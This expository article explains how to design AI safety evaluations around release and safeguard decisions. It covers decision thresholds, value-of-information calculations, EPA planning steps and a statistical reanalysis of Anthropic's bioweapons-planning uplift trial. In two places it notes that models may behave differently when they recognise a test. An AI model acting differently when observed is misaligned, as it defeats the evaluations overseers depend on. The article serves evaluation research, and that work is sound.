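# Designing AI safety experiments around specific regulatory or deployment decisions

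## What it means to design an experiment around a decision

AI safety experiments measure what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave, and how well the precautions around them work. Researchers call a structured test of this kind an evaluation. Developers commonly run evaluations on a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and government institutes and independent groups run more. Many evaluations only produce a score, while others are designed around a choice that somebody has to make, such as whether to release a model. In those, the designers decide before the first run which results would lead to which choice.

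A company reports that its new model scored 57% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, the skill of working out why a biology experiment has failed, and that its previous model scored 51%. A reader can't learn much from these scores about whether the new model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller example. Before running the test, the company registers with an outside party that a score below 60%, which is what novices with undergraduate science training score, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or higher would be weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further testing. If the company's head of safety also had until the end of the month to decide whether to release the model to customers with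 only the ordinary safeguards, they would release it at 57% but wait for a harder test at 63%.

A decision rule states, before the data arrive, which result leads to which action. If the rule switches from one action to another at a score of 60%, that score is its threshold. A study has decision relevance if at least one result it could plausibly give would change the decision. If everyone involved already expects a score near 85%, and would do the same thing at 75% or 95%, the test has no decision relevance, however carefully its designers wrote the questions. Designers can sometimes also estimate the value of information, which is how much better the decision is likely to be if the decision-maker learns the result first.

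A score below the 60% threshold is stronger evidence than a score above it. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench, so a model that fails the questions would very likely fail at the bench too, but a model that passes them might still be useless there. This makes it a rule-out test, in which the developer tries to show that the model is below a level of concern, and the precaution applies if the developer can't show this. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% gives fewer false negatives (dangerous systems judged safe) and more false positives (safe systems judged dangerous). The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and no amount of test data on the model can determine that.

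### Three aims of safety research

Safety experiments can inform a particular decision, but researchers also run them for other reasons. Curiosity-driven research is meant to explain a phenomenon, such as why a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. Training-oriented testing helps developers build the next version of a model, and they only need to compare it with the last one.

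*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper on digital product experiments from a roundtable of technology firms and universities, treats launching a product and learning about it as separate goals. It reports that Netflix runs some tests that will not lead to a launch whatever the result, and it describes an evaluation of how well a coding agent debugs programs. The evaluation score helps developers find and fix a weakness. Whether the weakness should block a release depends on how often users run into it and how much damage follows, which the score doesn't measure.

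Results designed to guide training are seldom enough to apply a rule, because they show how a model has changed without comparing it to a fixed reference point. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the model scored somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on each of six chemistry and biology tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the comparison slightly favors the model because the humans had faced a harder format on one test. A rule such as "add safeguards once the model matches experts" can be applied using the chart with expert scores, but not the original.

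In curiosity-driven work, a researcher sets up conditions that bring out a behaviour in order to understand it, and these conditions may look nothing like the system that a regulator or an executive has to judge. Such work often shows that the behaviour can occur. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. So a demonstration gives a decision-maker a reason to worry but no cut-off to use in the decision, though it may still change which rules people later consider writing.

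The standard a measurement must meet also depends on its purpose. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a test that does not measure what it is supposed to is a problem of scientific quality when academics compare models, but a failure of governance when a deployment or a safety certificate depends on it. Even a sound average can be the wrong quantity for a decision. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that one accuracy figure can hide wide differences between settings and groups of users, and the person deciding is usually responsible for one setting.

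### The choices, and who makes them

Five choices recur in this field.

| Choice | Who makes it | A result that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release: whether to deploy a model, meaning to make it available inside the company, to customers or to the public | The developer's executives | Novices with the model get much further toward making a weapon than novices without it |
| Access: which users get which abilities | The developer | Filters meant for the public make the model useless to vetted biologists |
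| Safeguards: which filters, monitoring and security to add | The developer, under its own policy or a legal duty | Hired testers get past the existing filters within a day |
| Legal coverage: which models or companies a rule applies to | Legislatures and regulators | Models below the legal cut-off match those above it on dangerous tasks |
| Pause: whether to stop training or deployment for a time | The developer's executives, or a government with the power to order it | Models speed up AI research sharply before protections are ready |

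Companies make most of these decisions themselves. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy based on it. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 25% on outside validation of these threat models because the approval is only internal.

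Deciding which models a law covers is different because lawmakers want a quantity they can check easily. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this count as a proxy for capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that such thresholds are imperfect and recommends basing them on the policy's intended outcome, with a way to replace the metric itself when it is no longer suitable. Businesses that run AI agents make similar choices on a smaller scale, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among them whether to give an agent more autonomy, send its work to a human reviewer or roll back a change.

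Developers publish some of this in two kinds of document. A system card, also called a model card or model report, accompanies a model and describes its abilities, risks and tests. A safety policy is a standing document that names capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. The early policies drew on the idea of an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have stated precautions in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In his main example, the capability, or tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial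 chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then make sure that even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model.

Karnofsky saw two attractions in such a promise. People can sign it whether they expect the capability next year or never, and it gives test designers a definite target, which is to find out whether a given model is close to the tripwire. Because tests are usually easier than the real task, a company can also leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the tripwire.

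Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of its policy, which he defended in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The new version keeps a table of thresholds but presents the full set of precautions as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

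### RAND's advice, and an objection to it

A developer's own staff can give a result to the executive who decides, but outside researchers first have to find a decision-maker, who may spend only a minute on their one-page summary. Kevin Wei of RAND, an American policy think tank, gave a talk on this problem in May 2025. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) advises researchers to begin choosing what to test by asking whether showing a capability in an AI system would lead policymakers to act. Policymakers have to care about the capability and be able to do something about it, either through an existing instrument, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or through a new one. Wei accepts that this may favour capabilities that are not the most worrying in isolation.

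The next step is to choose a method. Wei ranks methods by realism, and the more realistic ones take more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, are the least realistic. Open-ended questions, which the model answers in free text, come next, followed by long-form tasks, in which the model works through many steps toward a complex goal with little or no help. Uplift studies are the most realistic. They are usually randomised controlled trials in which some participants get an AI model and others do not, and the uplift is how much more successful the participants with the model are.

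The Carnegie Endowment's primer covers similar ground, starting from an ideal experiment that nobody can run. In it, researchers would tell capable people without expertise to build and release an actual weapon, half of them with the model's help. Researchers can instead use a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel, see at which steps the advice matters most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Or they can ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the dangerous task.

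Most evaluations in 2024 were of that last, quick kind. They can rule out a risk when a model fails them, but a pass doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer studies can provide stronger evidence, but Anthropic found that they took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Human trials also produce noisy results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

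Wei's last piece of advice is to tie each result to a risk model (an account of how the harm would come about), a threshold and a policy lever, because a bare number means little to a policymaker. The advice applies directly to training-oriented testing. Wei argues that if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, comparisons between neighbouring versions never look alarming, even though the total increase can be large.

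One worry is that researchers who choose topics by whether they would move policymakers will drift toward frightening demonstrations. A finding that a model cannot do what was feared will move nobody and may never be published. Developers face the opposite temptation, to reassure. Grey and Segerie call it "safetywashing" when gains in capability are passed off as advances in safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to avoid both. A staff member wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's strategy is to "explain not persuade".

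Writing the decision rule before the experiment answers part of the objection. The researcher has to state which finding would support leaving things as they are, so even a dull result has a consequence. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they set those scores before the run. Reed and colleagues checked three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 and found that none gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

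However, the rule does not help with choosing a topic, and someone who wants to raise an alarm can set a low threshold. The test format also needs to be chosen in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who chose the format after seeing these scores could have reported either a clear improvement or none.

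A rule also doesn't remove the interests of the people who apply it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, and Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. But a harsh consequence can make a rule look strong while biasing the measurement it depends on. This seems to me the most serious difficulty with if-then commitments as companies first wrote them.

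Researchers disagree about how much to fix in advance. Chou and colleagues were divided over whether to require written hypotheses before every test, with some arguing that this would produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed staff. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

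## Calculating in advance whether a result could change the decision

Suppose a developer must choose between its ordinary safeguards and a stricter set for a new model that is ready for release. Its staff think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would give real help to someone planning a serious attack. Releasing a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards would do $100 million of harm on average. The strict safeguards would prevent that harm, but they cost $15 million whether or not the model is dangerous, because they turn away legitimate users and need staff to run them. These figures are made up to illustrate how a developer can work out what a test is worth before running it.

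The expected loss of an action is the loss in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case, added together. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm and C the cost of strict safeguards, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

- ordinary safeguards: p × L = 0.10 × 100 = 10
- strict safeguards: C = 15

So if the developer learns nothing more, it should release with ordinary safeguards. The two actions are equally good when p × L = C, which gives a break-even probability of C / L = 15%. A test result can change the decision only if it raises the developer's probability from 10% to above 15%.

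This way of thinking about data dates from the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000; first published in 1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, including how much data is worth buying. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966) by asking how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant who already knows the answer.

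### What a test is worth

If the clairvoyant reports that the model is safe, the developer uses ordinary safeguards and loses nothing. If the report is that the model is dangerous, the developer pays $15 million for strict safeguards. Before hearing the answer, the developer expects to lose 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, compared with 10 if it never asks. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

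min(p × L, C) − p × C = 10 − 1.5 = 8.5

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, which is the expected loss of the better action. No test can be worth more than this amount, so the developer can turn down a $9 million test without looking at its design.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, and the test would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 in 170), and a cleared model has a 2.4% chance (20 in 830). Since the break-even probability is 15%, the developer should add strict safeguards after a positive result and keep the ordinary ones after a negative result. It would then add strict safeguards 17% of the time and release a dangerous model by mistake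 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.17 × 15 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.55. The test lowers the expected loss from 10 to 4.55, so it is worth 5.45.

The general formula for the expected value of imperfect information takes the best action after each possible result r and weights it by how likely that result is:

min(p × L, C) − the sum over all r of P(r) × min(P(dangerous given r) × L, C)

A weaker test catches 50% of dangerous models and clears 60% of safe ones. Out of the same 1,000 models, it flags 50 dangerous ones and 360 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 12% chance of being dangerous, which is still below 15%. The developer should therefore release with ordinary safeguards whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing even if it is free. A developer that added strict safeguards after every positive result would expect to lose 11.15, which is worse than not testing.

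To check quickly whether a test is relevant to the decision, its designers can calculate the probability after the most alarming result it could give and after the most reassuring one. If both fall on the same side of the break-even probability, no result can change the decision. The answer depends on the developer's starting probability as well as on the test, as the next table shows (figures in millions of dollars).

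| Starting probability of danger | Better action without a test | Perfect information | Good test (80%, 90%) | Weak test (50%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ordinary safeguards | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Ordinary safeguards | 4.25 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 10% | Ordinary safeguards | 8.50 | 5.45 | 0 |
| 15% | Either | 12.75 | 8.93 | 1.28 |
| 30% | Strict safeguards | 10.50 | 4.35 | 0 |
| 50% | Strict safeguards | 7.50 | 0 | 0 |

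Information is most valuable when the developer is nearly indifferent between the two actions. The good test has some value at any starting probability between about 2% and 44%. Below that range, even a positive result wouldn't raise the probability enough to change the decision, and above it, even a negative result wouldn't lower it enough. The weak test has value only between about 12% and 17%.

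Changing the losses has a similar effect. With the starting probability back at 10%, the good test is useful if the harm from a dangerous model is between about $32 million and $622 million. Above $622 million, the 2.4% chance of danger that remains after a negative result is enough to justify strict safeguards, so the developer should add them without testing. This is uncomfortable because people most want to test for the gravest risks. Moving the test's threshold, as explained below, is part of the solution.

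### The cost of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that the test takes no time. If the developer holds the model back while the test runs, it loses revenue and its customers lose the use of the model. Suppose this costs $1 million a week. The good test is then worth $0.45 million if it takes five weeks, and it costs more than it is worth if it takes six. A cruder test that catches 60% of dangerous models and clears 85% of safe ones is worth $3.08 million before the cost of delay. If it takes one week, its net value is $2.08 million, which is more than the good test is worth at five weeks. A long test may also finish when there is little left to decide. Anthropic's long studies, for example, finished after more powerful models were available.

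The developer could also release the model with ordinary safeguards and test it at the same time. If the harm builds up evenly over a 50-week product life, and strict safeguards can still stop any remaining harm, a six-week test is worth 4.80, because its result applies to the remaining 44 weeks. This only works if the developer can reverse the release, which it can't do if the harm comes all at once or if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone may have kept a copy.

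Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value. In the standard example, from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974, a society that preserves wilderness can still build on it later, but it can't undo the building. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts the loss of this option as part of the damage from wrongly permitting a harmful technology. Waiting is therefore worth more when people expect to learn something soon, for example from better tests.

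Drug regulators face the same choice between acting now and learning more. The law in the United States and Canada requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works but doesn't specify how much, and regulators have traditionally taken it to mean two well-controlled trials. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025) proposes a definition based on the value of information, in which evidence is substantial when the expected net health value of further research is zero or less. The calculation subtracts the health that patients lose while they wait for a better drug.

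In the paper's first example, a new drug cures about 65% of patients and the existing treatment about 55%, but both figures are uncertain, and the new drug could be worse. A further trial would take two years, during which patients on the old treatment would lose a total of 127.4 years of good health. A better-informed choice would save 435.5 years of good health over the ten years in which doctors use the drug. The trial would therefore produce a net gain of 308.1 years, so the evidence is not yet substantial and the regulator should wait.

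The second example involves a disease with worse treatments, where the new drug cures about 39% of patients and the old one 34%. The regulator here favors risk, so it values a year of health more if it comes from the more uncertain drug. Further research would save 80.0 years of health and lose 254.5, a net loss of 174.5, so the regulator should approve the drug now. For a regulator that doesn't favor risk, the same research would save 526.8 years and lose 63.7, so it should wait. The evidence about the drug is identical in both cases, and the decision changes only because of the regulator's attitude to risk. The estimates come from just ten simulated draws, which is fine for an illustration but far too few for a real decision.

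The developer can use the same rule to decide when to stop testing. Perfect information would add only $2.0 million of value after a negative result on the good test, compared with $7.9 million after a positive one. If keeping the model off the market costs $1 million a week, a follow-up test has to finish within two weeks after a negative result and within about eight after a positive one. With $500 million of harm at stake, perfect information is worth more after a negative result ($11.7 million) than after a positive one. A developer facing large harms should therefore put more effort into checking its reassuring results than its alarming ones.

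### Setting the threshold when one mistake is worse

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, does this with signal detection theory, a method for drawing conclusions from noisy measurements. The theory compares how often dangerous and safe models produce a given result. The developer should take precautions if the result is more common among dangerous models by at least this factor:

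(P(safe) / P(dangerous)) × (extra cost of a false positive / extra cost of a false negative)

In the example, safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. A false positive costs $15 million more than correctly leaving a safe model alone. A false negative costs $85 million more than correctly catching a dangerous model, because the developer would have had to pay for strict safeguards anyway. A positive result therefore justifies precautions only if it is more than 9 × 15/85, or about 1.59, times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. A positive result on the good test easily meets this threshold, since it is eight times as common (80% against 10%), but one on the weak test is only 1.25 times as common (50% against 40%) and does not justify precautions.

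Now suppose safe models score 0 on average, dangerous models score 2, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Kaivanto's formula gives a best cut-off of 1.23. A test with that cut-off catches 78% of dangerous models and clears 89% of safe ones, so it performs almost the same as the good test. If the harm is $1 billion instead of $100 million, the best cut-off falls to about 0.01, and the test catches 98% of dangerous models but clears only half of the safe ones.

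Lowering the cut-off recovers some of the value that the good test lost when the harm was very large. With $1 billion at stake and the cut-off at 1.23, the test is useless, because a negative result can't justify ordinary safeguards. With the cut-off at 0.01, the test is worth about $4.5 million, because a negative result is now strong enough evidence that the model is safe. Kaivanto contrasts setting the cut-off according to the stakes with the common scientific habit of fixing the false positive rate at 5%. In this example, a 5% rate would put the cut-off at 1.64, and the test would miss 36% of dangerous models whether the potential harm was $100 million or $1 billion.

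If one kind of mistake is sufficiently worse than the other, the best cut-off moves so far out that practically no result could cross it. Kaivanto argues that a regulator should then stop waiting for evidence and give a red light if wrongly permitting the technology is the far worse mistake, or a green light if wrongly blocking it is. Between these cases, the regulator should give an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. How much worse one mistake must be depends on how well current science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. If it can't tell them apart at all, even a small difference is enough to justify a red or green light. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why some people who distrust risk research want to ban an innovation while others want no restrictions.

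The formula works only if losses are finite. Some people hold that no benefit could justify any risk of a particular catastrophe, which makes L infinite. The break-even probability is then zero, and no test short of absolute proof could support a release. Kaivanto treats such absolute values as a departure from the standard theory of rational choice, because they rule out weighing one mistake against another, as the calculation requires. He grants only that they give clear recommendations within a group that shares them.

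A middle option is also useful when a test has too few questions to give a clear answer. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a set of checks for AI systems that advise doctors. It gives each measurement a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance variation in the sample. The system passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if it is all on the unacceptable side. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive and a larger test set is needed.

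The company described earlier had planned to release its model if it scored below 60% on a troubleshooting test, and the model scored 57%. If the test had 200 questions, the confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so the result is inconclusive under the three-way rule. The test would need about 1,050 questions for a score of 57% to count as a pass. Tests for very rare harms need far larger samples, as developers of driverless cars have found.

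An inconclusive result also needs a planned action. In a rule-out test, the natural choice is to apply the precaution until more data arrive. Whether to collect more data is another value-of-information question, in which the value of the data has to be weighed against the harm from delay. Regulators often handle inconclusive cases with a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can try out a product for a limited time on a limited number of users while the regulator watches. These limits reduce the harm if allowing the product turns out to be a mistake.

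The three-way rule accounts for measurement uncertainty but not for a badly chosen threshold. One of Bellibatlu and colleagues' checks counts how many patients would get a different decision if a hospital recorded the same facts slightly differently. When they varied the threshold, a system failed this check at 5% and passed at 7.5%, and the result was not inconclusive at any threshold they tried. They describe their thresholds as starting points from the medical literature that each user should adjust.

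### A procedure from environmental regulation

To write a good rule, people need a formula and agreement on what it applies to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a seven-step procedure for this, the data quality objectives process, which it recommends to anyone collecting environmental data to make a decision. EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) uses the example of a waste incinerator in the Midwest. The plant has begun to burn batteries and electrical appliances, and its managers worry that the ash now contains too much cadmium, a toxic metal, to go to an ordinary landfill.

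*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar sequence for AI. In its example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The table compares the two cases. The figures in the AI column are invented for illustration.

| Step | Incinerator ash | AI system |
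|---|---|---|
| 1. State the problem | New kinds of waste may have put dangerous levels of cadmium in the ash | Developers employed at power stations or waterworks could use the system to attack their employer's network |
| 2. Identify the goal | Decide whether each container goes to a hazardous-waste landfill or a cheaper municipal one | Decide whether to deploy the system or restrict it |
| 3. Identify information inputs | Cadmium that leaches from the ash in a standard laboratory test, and the federal limit | How often the system's code gets from one machine to another without detection, and security experts' view of what is dangerous |
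| 4. Define the boundaries | One container at a time, tested within 48 hours of loading | Infrastructure in one country over the next year |
| 5. Develop the analytic approach | If the true mean is 1.0 mg per litre or more, use the hazardous-waste landfill; otherwise use the municipal one | If the true success rate is 20% or more, restrict the system; otherwise deploy it |
| 6. Specify performance criteria | At most a 5% chance of clearing ash that is at the limit, and a 20% chance of rejecting ash at 0.75 mg per litre | At most a 5% chance of clearing a system at 20%, and a 20% chance of restricting one at 10% |
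| 7. Plan how to obtain the data | The cheapest sampling plan that meets step 6, preferably for under $2,500 | About 85 attempts on networks built for the test |

The early steps narrow the work considerably. Gekker and colleagues' decision-maker cares about insiders, who already know the building and the network, so the system's skill at researching a target from outside doesn't matter much. If the country has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to design a nuclear scenario.

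In step 5 the planners pretend that they will learn the true value exactly, so they can choose which quantity the decision should depend on without also arguing about statistics. EPA suggests the mean for chemicals that cause cancer through long exposure, and sometimes a high percentile for chemicals that can make people ill quickly. The choice also matters in AI tests. A system that succeeds in only 5% of attempts looks weak on average, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts without getting caught has a 92% chance of at least one success. The planners might then do better to base the rule on the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

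In Step 6, the planners stop assuming perfect knowledge. They choose a baseline, which they will believe unless the data give strong evidence against it. The incinerator's planners assume that the ash is hazardous, because wrongly sending it to a municipal landfill could endanger people's health, while the opposite mistake only costs the company money. They also define a gray region from 0.75 to 1.0 mg per litre, where the ash is acceptable but too close to the limit to classify reliably. They tolerate a high rate of false positives there, since avoiding them would take many more samples.

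The width of the gray region largely determines the size of the study. In the AI example it runs from 10% to 20%, and 85 attempts are enough. If the planners also wanted to clear most systems with a true success rate of 15%, they would need about 370 attempts. EPA therefore expects planners to go back and forth between steps 6 and 7 until they have balanced the cost of the study against the risk of error. It warns them against choosing error rates of 5% and 20% out of habit. The incinerator's planners also use those rates, but they took the 5% from federal regulations and based the 20% on experience and an economic analysis, which weighed the cost of sampling against the cost of sending clean ash to the hazardous-waste landfill.

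EPA also points out that the chance of at least one error grows when a study informs several decisions. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten areas, the model is right at the threshold in all of them, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false negative is about 40%. The developer can reduce this by setting a stricter error limit in each area, but this requires larger tests or accepting more false positives.

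Gekker and colleagues add that everyone should agree on the threshold during the design phase, because a dispute then does much less damage than one over the final results. They therefore prefer to set thresholds for a system's capabilities rather than for overall risk, which experts find harder to agree on. A capability threshold should be easy to measure, closely connected to the harm in question, and clear enough that experts who see the same results would agree on whether the system has crossed it.

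Not every study fits this procedure. EPA has a separate branch for estimation, where researchers want to know the size of something but no well-defined decision depends directly on the answer. They set a limit on how uncertain the estimate may be instead of writing a decision rule. A study that helps officials work out their regulatory options may belong in this branch.

### When the inputs are guesses

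In practice, nobody knows that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous or that it would do $100 million of harm. Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups will fight over every input, and offers his decision model mainly as a structure for reasoning about regulation. For general-purpose AI models, he argues that people can use them in so many ways that nobody can list the possible interventions and the costs of getting each one wrong. Decision theorists also still disagree about how to measure uncertainty and how people should respond to it (Bradley, 2014, *Decision Theory*).

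One answer is that the developer can't avoid these judgments by refusing to write them down. If it releases the model with ordinary safeguards, it is acting as if the chance of danger is below 15%, or the harm is smaller than assumed, or the strict safeguards are more expensive than assumed. That is a good reason to state the numbers so that colleagues can argue with them, although stating them doesn't make them accurate.

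A better answer is sensitivity analysis, in which the developer changes the inputs and sees when the advice changes. Suppose one executive thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would use ordinary safeguards today, while another thinks the chance is 30% and would use strict ones. The earlier table shows that both should be willing to pay almost $2 million for the good test, and both would act on its result, so they can agree to run it without first agreeing on the probability.

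The developer has to vary the inputs together as well as one at a time. The test has some value if the chance of danger is 3% and the harm is $100 million, or if the chance is 10% and the harm is $50 million. But it has no value if the chance is 3% and the harm is $50 million. Sometimes the advice changes within the range of inputs that reasonable people accept. The analysis then shows which disagreement matters, but the decision-makers still have to resolve it.

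The test's accuracy is the hardest input to defend. To find out whether a test catches 80% of dangerous models, researchers would need many models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists for most severe risks. The figure could also be much too high if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

An overrated test can do damage, depending on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose the good test really catches only 30% of dangerous models. With a 10% chance of danger, the developer would have used ordinary safeguards anyway, so the test still catches some dangerous models the developer would have missed, and is worth $1.2 million. With a 30% chance of danger, the developer would have used strict safeguards, but now removes them whenever the test is negative. Its expected loss rises from $15 million to $23.4 million. Sensitivity analysis shows that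 in this second case the test must catch at least 63% of dangerous models to be worth using, but not whether it does. Developers therefore need much better evidence of a test's accuracy before using it to remove a safeguard than before using it to add one.

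## Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial and what became of its threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards were needed for two models it was ready to release, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 added filters that monitor conversations in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also required tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

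Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force that month, committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use one of these weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most harm.

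Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) were rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A model would get ASL-3 unless the company could show that it was below this threshold, so an unclear result led to the same action as a clear finding that the model was above it. The card also describes rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold but are harder to run and usually need human participants.

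One team tested for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The first team tested versions of each model from several stages of training, and the report to the decision-makers included every version's scores.

### The trial

The test closest to the real question was an uplift study. Anthropic hired people through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed so that it wouldn't refuse. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

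Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the average score of a group that had a model by that of the internet-only group. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic considered these limits cautious because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which also takes materials, laboratory skill and persistence.

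The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without a model. Deloitte had updated its marking scheme since the previous round, and the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 under the new scheme.

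Opus 4 was therefore below the acceptable limit, and Anthropic gave it the stricter safeguards anyway.

### Telling 2.53 from 2.8

If the internet-only group averages 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times means an average of 70%. The Opus 4 group fell 7 points short of that, in a trial with about nine people in each group. A confidence interval would show whether chance could explain the gap, but calculating one requires knowing what the ± figures mean, and Anthropic doesn't define them.

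They could be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied. The standard error, which is the uncertainty in a group's average, is then 13 / √9 = 4.33 percentage points. The usual approximation for a ratio of two averages works with its natural logarithm:

standard error of ln(uplift) = √((4.33 / 25)² + (4.33 / 63)²) = 0.186

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On the original scale, the interval runs from 2.53 divided by e<sup>1.96 × 0.186</sup> (1.44) to 2.53 multiplied by it, or from 1.8 to 3.6. The ± figures could also be standard errors or 95% margins of error on the averages. The table gives the interval for each reading, assuming nine people per group where group size matters.

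| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (measured uplift 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (measured uplift 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error on the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last reading is hard to believe. A standard error of 13 points among nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0% to 100% and average 25%, they can vary that much only when almost everyone scores near one end or the other. The middle reading has some support elsewhere in the card. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests. That ± must be a margin on the average, because a yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of about 12 points.

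On every reading, the interval for Opus 4 contains the limit of 2.8, so the trial doesn't establish whether the true uplift was above or below it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the internet-only group, whose low average is the denominator of the ratio. If that group's true average were 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would give an uplift of 2.86, above the limit.

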